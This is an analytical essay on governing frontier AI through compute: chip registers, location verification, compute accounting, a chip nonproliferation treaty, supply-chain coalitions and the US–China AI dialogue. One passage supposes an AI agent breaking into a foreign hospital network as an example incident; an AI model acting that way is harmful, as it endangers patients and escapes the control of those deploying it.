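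Governments could use compute to learn more about what developers are doing, for example by keeping an international register of AI chips. They could steer compute towards uses they consider beneficial. They could also enforce limits, for instance by restricting the links between chips so that buyers can't join them into a large cluster. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable.

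### Barnett's plan for keeping restraint possible

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided in a few years that they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. But the question also matters to governments that only want to slow or steer AI, because they would need largely the same monitoring.

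Barnett assumes a regime based on a draft treaty from 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*:

- No developer may train a model with more than a set amount of compute.
- Owners move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
- Monitoring systems verify that nobody uses the chips for forbidden training, and resist tampering.
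- Governments track chip production, so that new chips go only to monitored data centres.
- Governments restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on more efficient training.
- Each state lets the others verify that it complies.

Developers could keep running existing models. The regime focuses on training because a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive, so no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. A dangerous model is therefore much easier to prevent than to contain. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is broad enough to include models that could substantially help someone build a directly harmful one.

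Barnett identifies fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Ways to lose control, with Barnett's rating |
|---|---|
| Hardware | existing chips become untraceable (difficult to reverse); new production becomes untraceable (difficult); developers defeat the monitoring (reversible) |
| Training limits | training spreads across many small clusters (difficult); algorithms improve (almost impossible); new methods need far less compute (almost impossible); research restrictions fail (difficult) |
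| Dangerous models | someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can operate by itself (all almost impossible) |
| Politics | society depends on AI (difficult); AI companies gain influence (reversible); states refuse inspections (reversible); states lack the means or will to enforce rules (reversible); geopolitics changes (difficult) |

The number of existing chips that governments can't trace matters more than the share. If inspectors found 99.4 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI estimates the world has, about 100,000 would be missing, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. States that expect a ban may also stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

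Barnett thinks new chips are much easier to track than those already sold, because so few plants make them. Barnett therefore recommends keeping the supply chain concentrated and using export controls to stop chipmaking equipment from spreading to more states, or at least allowing it only in places likely to accept future inspections. Barnett also wants new chips to report their location at all times and small buyers to rent compute from large cloud companies instead of owning chips.

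The advice on renting would suit inspectors but leave many countries with the weakest kind of access to compute. Barnett expects the recommended measures to cost relatively little today, which is plausible for location reports. But a concentrated supply chain has a less obvious drawback, because everyone who depends on it shares the risk of a blockade of Taiwan.

Barnett also argues that governments should act early because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. That uncertainty is a good reason for measures that impose little burden and keep options open, such as registering chips, but a weaker reason for burdensome ones, since it could justify almost any restriction.

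### How inspectors could verify an agreement

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines how rival states could check on each other. It recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for undeclared data centres, which a government might hide or split into many small sites. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave.

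Later chips could prove where they are. A trusted server would send the chip a coded challenge, and the chip would sign the reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light,

distance from the server ≤ speed of light × response time / 2

A reply within one millisecond places the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. The weakness is that an owner who extracted the chip's key could answer from a different machine.

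Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. In "compute accounting", a data centre's operator declares its work, inspectors check samples, and the operator has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for 92 per cent of them. If the operators of ten such sites could pool their unexplained hours, each would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

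Another method is for inspectors to let groups of 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with chips outside the group. The slow connection would be enough to send answers to users but not to train a large model. This method needs only minor changes to existing technology, whereas most of the methods in the study need years of research.

The study also finds that export controls make verification easier, because fewer governments have to take part when fewer of them have much compute. In the extreme case, the United States might keep its lead through strong chip controls and very good protection against theft of model weights. It could then govern frontier AI for a while through domestic law alone. That would be simple to administer but would leave everyone else dependent on American law and politics.

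### A nonproliferation treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions, modelled on those of the nuclear industry, that would reinforce one another. Governments would require risk assessments and safety tests for the largest training runs. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that national regulators applied them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met those standards. The United States, its allies and the leading companies could also train frontier models in a joint project.

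Supply concentration makes the chip agreement plausible. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. Only five places would have to take an active part: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a register of chips. The threat to withhold chips would also remain effective, because chips become outdated too quickly for a state to stay at the frontier by stockpiling them.

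Belfield compares the joint allied project with projects run by private companies or a single government, and judges it best for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but worst for feasibility. The allies would have some bargaining power, since they could in theory pool their chipmaking, energy and researchers in a project without the United States. But Belfield doubts that East Asian countries that rely on American protection could credibly threaten to do this.

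These plans differ mainly in China's role. Barnett wants a regime that the United States and China both accept, with each bringing in its allies. Belfield considers an agency of American allies more likely, and would use access to chips to persuade other states to join. That could work for a country that buys all its advanced chips abroad, but China makes some of its own and so has much less reason to comply.

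### Does diversification weaken oversight?

The apparent conflict between diversification and oversight rests on three premises:

1. Governments may need to limit frontier AI, and controlling chips is a practical way to do it.
2. Such limits work better when few plants and companies make the chips.
3. Supply-chain coalitions aim to add suppliers.

If all three premises are true, coalitions seem to make frontier AI harder to govern. Many people reject the first premise because they think that governments will not need such limits or that other rules would work better. Even if the first premise is true, the conclusion follows only if the new suppliers appear at a step that governments would use for control, because the second premise is about chips and the third is about suppliers of anything.

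A step in the chip supply chain blocks a buyer only if every supplier at that step refuses. Suppose a state outside the rules wants chips. Chipmakers can refuse to sell to it, and suppliers of lithography machines can refuse to equip any chipmaker that does. Assume each supplier has an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing. With one supplier at each step, the chance that at least one step blocks the state is 99 per cent. With five chipmakers, it is still 96 per cent because there is only one machine supplier. With five suppliers at each step, it falls to 83 per cent.

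The example flatters machine suppliers, since a plant that already has its machines can run for some time without new ones. But it shows why the same number of new suppliers can have very different effects:

| New supplier | Chip plants to watch | Ability to refuse chips |
|---|---|---|
| gallium or rare-earth refinery | no change | almost no change |
| another TSMC plant in a partner country | more | little change |
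| second leading chipmaker, under common rules | more | both companies must refuse |
| advanced chipmaker in a state outside the rules | more, and inspectors may not get in | refusal fails for that state and its customers |
| second EUV maker outside the rules | potentially many more | main barrier disappears |

Pax Silica's work on refining is nearly irrelevant to whether governments can track compute. A gallium refinery in Australia adds no AI chips that inspectors would have to find, and cheaper gallium would hardly increase the number of chips. The refinery would weaken China's leverage, but China has never used that leverage to enforce limits on AI training.

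New chip plants in partner countries increase the risk that chips will be diverted unnoticed, but the increase is manageable. Suppose each plant has a 1 per cent chance a year of an unnoticed diversion. The chance of at least one in a given year is 18 per cent with 20 plants and 26 per cent with 30. Inspectors could bring the figure for 30 plants back to 18 per cent by reducing the risk at each plant to about 0.67 per cent. This would take more staff and better records, but the expense would be small compared with the cost of an advanced plant.

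Such plants may even help governance, because a country that can rely on several suppliers that follow the rules has less reason to build a chip industry outside them.

The conflict is most serious for chipmaking equipment. If a state that rejects inspections obtains advanced machines, it can produce chips that nobody else can count or withhold. Barnett's minimum condition would still allow new plants in Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden, provided the host governments were likely to accept inspections. The coalition's aims and Barnett's are compatible as long as members diversify where chips come from without letting the machines spread more widely.

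They are harder to reconcile on alliances. Barnett warns that a restraint agreement becomes more difficult as more states develop advanced AI and fewer align clearly with the United States or China. Kazakhstan and Singapore benefit from dealing with both powers, but if many more states did the same, Washington and Beijing would be less able to settle the rules between them. In this case, a wider spread of power does make oversight harder, even without new chip factories.

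### China's own chip industry

China is already the largest exception to the concentration of chip supply. Its chipmakers have no EUV machines, but they can make fairly advanced chips with older lithography. Sastry and colleagues mention such substitutes, which are significantly less efficient.

Published figures for Chinese output are mostly estimates and plans. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each has roughly four fifths of an H100's computing power, so meeting that target would add the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could keep output below the target.

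In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was trying to build its own chip industry but was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Belfield similarly judged in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away.

This is a good reply if the aim is to keep China from leading in AI, but less convincing if the aim is to govern AI everywhere. Huawei's planned output for 2026 is only about 3 per cent of the world's estimated stock of AI compute, yet it would fill nearly five clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. A global limit on training would need inspectors in Chinese plants and data centres, who could enter only with China's consent.

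Access to American chips has also become less useful as a reward. Bessent said that Chinese customers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy with a licence. If China prefers to develop its own chips even when it can buy better ones, an offer to sell it more will not persuade it to accept inspections. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus in China that further American controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Chinese state media have an interest in saying so, but the small number of H200 orders fits the claim.

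A government that wants to use the concentration of chip supply to make AI safer has more bargaining power if it negotiates while China still needs foreign chipmaking machines and memory chips.

### Better algorithms and hidden chips

Even perfect control over chips would become less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. For a model that now takes 100,000 chips a month to train, the two ends of that range give very different results:

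| Years from now | Chips needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips needed if it rises sixtyfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 28 |
| 3 | 3,700 | fewer than 1 |
| 5 | 410 | fewer than 1 |

A regime that monitored every cluster of more than 1,000 chips would catch this training run for about four years at the low rate and just over one year at the high rate. Better methods for training across separate sites would shorten both periods, because a developer could combine several clusters that each fall below the threshold.

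Sastry and colleagues reply that the best models will still need the most compute, as long as more compute keeps making models better. Governments could then keep monitoring the frontier even as older capabilities come to need less compute. This works if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, as in a military competition, but not if a capability is dangerous whoever has it, such as the ability to design a biological weapon.

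Barnett's answer is to restrict the research itself, perhaps by interviewing the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier. That would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and interviews would reveal little once AI systems did most of the research. Sastry and colleagues more modestly suggest using the time gained from chip controls to develop defences against models that governments can't oversee, with compute that they can oversee.

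Smuggling weakens every version of the plan because chips that disappear from the records are hard to find again. However, smugglers still depend on the same few plants for new chips.

### Misuse by those who control the supply

The power to cut off a reckless developer's access to compute can also be used against a critic, a competitor or an inconvenient ally. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may capture the officials who run compute governance and that governments may use it to entrench themselves. They observed in 2024 that cloud companies did not seem to use their power for political ends. They also described control over compute as fairly widely distributed, a description that is harder to defend now that five American companies own most AI chips.

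One proposed safeguard would let chips start a very large training run only after several parties, such as regulators and independent auditors, had approved it with cryptographic signatures. Like the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one person, this would stop any single party from acting alone, but it would also give each party a veto over other people's research. The parties would also have to learn enough about a developer's plans to judge them, so they might leak its secrets.

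Belfield recognises that outsiders might see the Secure Chips Agreement as an unfair division of the world, a common complaint about the nuclear treaty. He replies that current export controls already divide countries, and that the agreement would at least tell an excluded state how to qualify. This is persuasive if technical inspectors decide who qualifies, but much less so if the United States decides alone and can change its mind for commercial reasons.

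Narrow rules would help. Only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip, according to an estimate by Sastry and colleagues that Belfield cites, so governments could exempt almost all computers. Governments could also publish the reasons for each refusal, allow appeals and review the controls regularly.

Such limits also have a practical advantage, because they may prolong the concentration of chip supply that makes compute governance possible. If the states in charge bind themselves to use chip controls only for safety, their partners have less reason to develop their own chips.

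### Could Pax Silica carry safety rules?

Pax Silica brings together many of the governments that a chip agreement would need, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of Belfield's five, are only partners. Its members could register chips and inspect data centres on their own territory, but they couldn't commit TSMC's plants in Taiwan or ASML's exports, so a separate agreement on chips would have to include both governments.

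The coalition's texts offer little basis for governing frontier AI. The *Pax Silica Declaration* recognises that "trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity, and its signatories want to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". This language could support rules on who receives chips or how well developers protect model weights, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model or report a training run.

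The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* gives little support for restraint. Its signatories want developers to be able to "test, deploy, and scale" secure and trusted AI, and they present testing as something regulation should make easier, not as a duty. Their support for open models could help smaller companies and countries, but Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model's weights almost impossible to reverse.

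The difference is partly about what counts as a danger. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, said in June 2026 that American officials see AI danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security", according to The National. That view gives more support to careful release of models that are good at hacking than to limits on training, which are meant to prevent dangers nobody has yet seen.

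Members can still adopt stricter rules of their own. The EU, for example, signed the Declaration, and its AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with very large amounts of compute. Members would find it harder to agree on a common rule, since Pax Silica grew quickly by requiring so little of them.

Two of the coalition's projects could still help with oversight. The cargo records that Pax Pass would collect come close to the chain of custody Belfield proposes. The San Francisco working group on technology security could agree on a common register of AI chips. Members might accept both as protection against smuggling, and could later use the records to verify limits on training. But people who had accepted a register to stop smuggling might reasonably object if governments then used it to monitor their research.

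### The US–China AI dialogue

Pax Silica has no Chinese member, so it can't provide the mutual verification that Barnett considers necessary. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed on a separate forum. The two governments would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The American text calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses "AI", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

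The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital network in the other, the first country's officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

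In November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen that month, he said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

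None of these aims involves counting chips or inspecting data centres, and the trade talks don't cover this either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the two countries' new Board of Trade appears to leave out advanced semiconductors, AI and export controls. The United States would find it awkward to negotiate over chips, because the controls it could offer to relax are also its main means of staying ahead.

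Shared testing methods would still be useful, since governments can't agree on when to restrain AI if they measure its dangers differently. Barnett suggests the United States and China could next tell each other where their largest data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. The American–Soviet START treaties are an encouraging precedent, because two governments that deeply distrusted each other accepted inspections of their nuclear sites. But those governments already had large arsenals to count, whereas the United States and China would have to agree on inspections while still building up their AI capacity.
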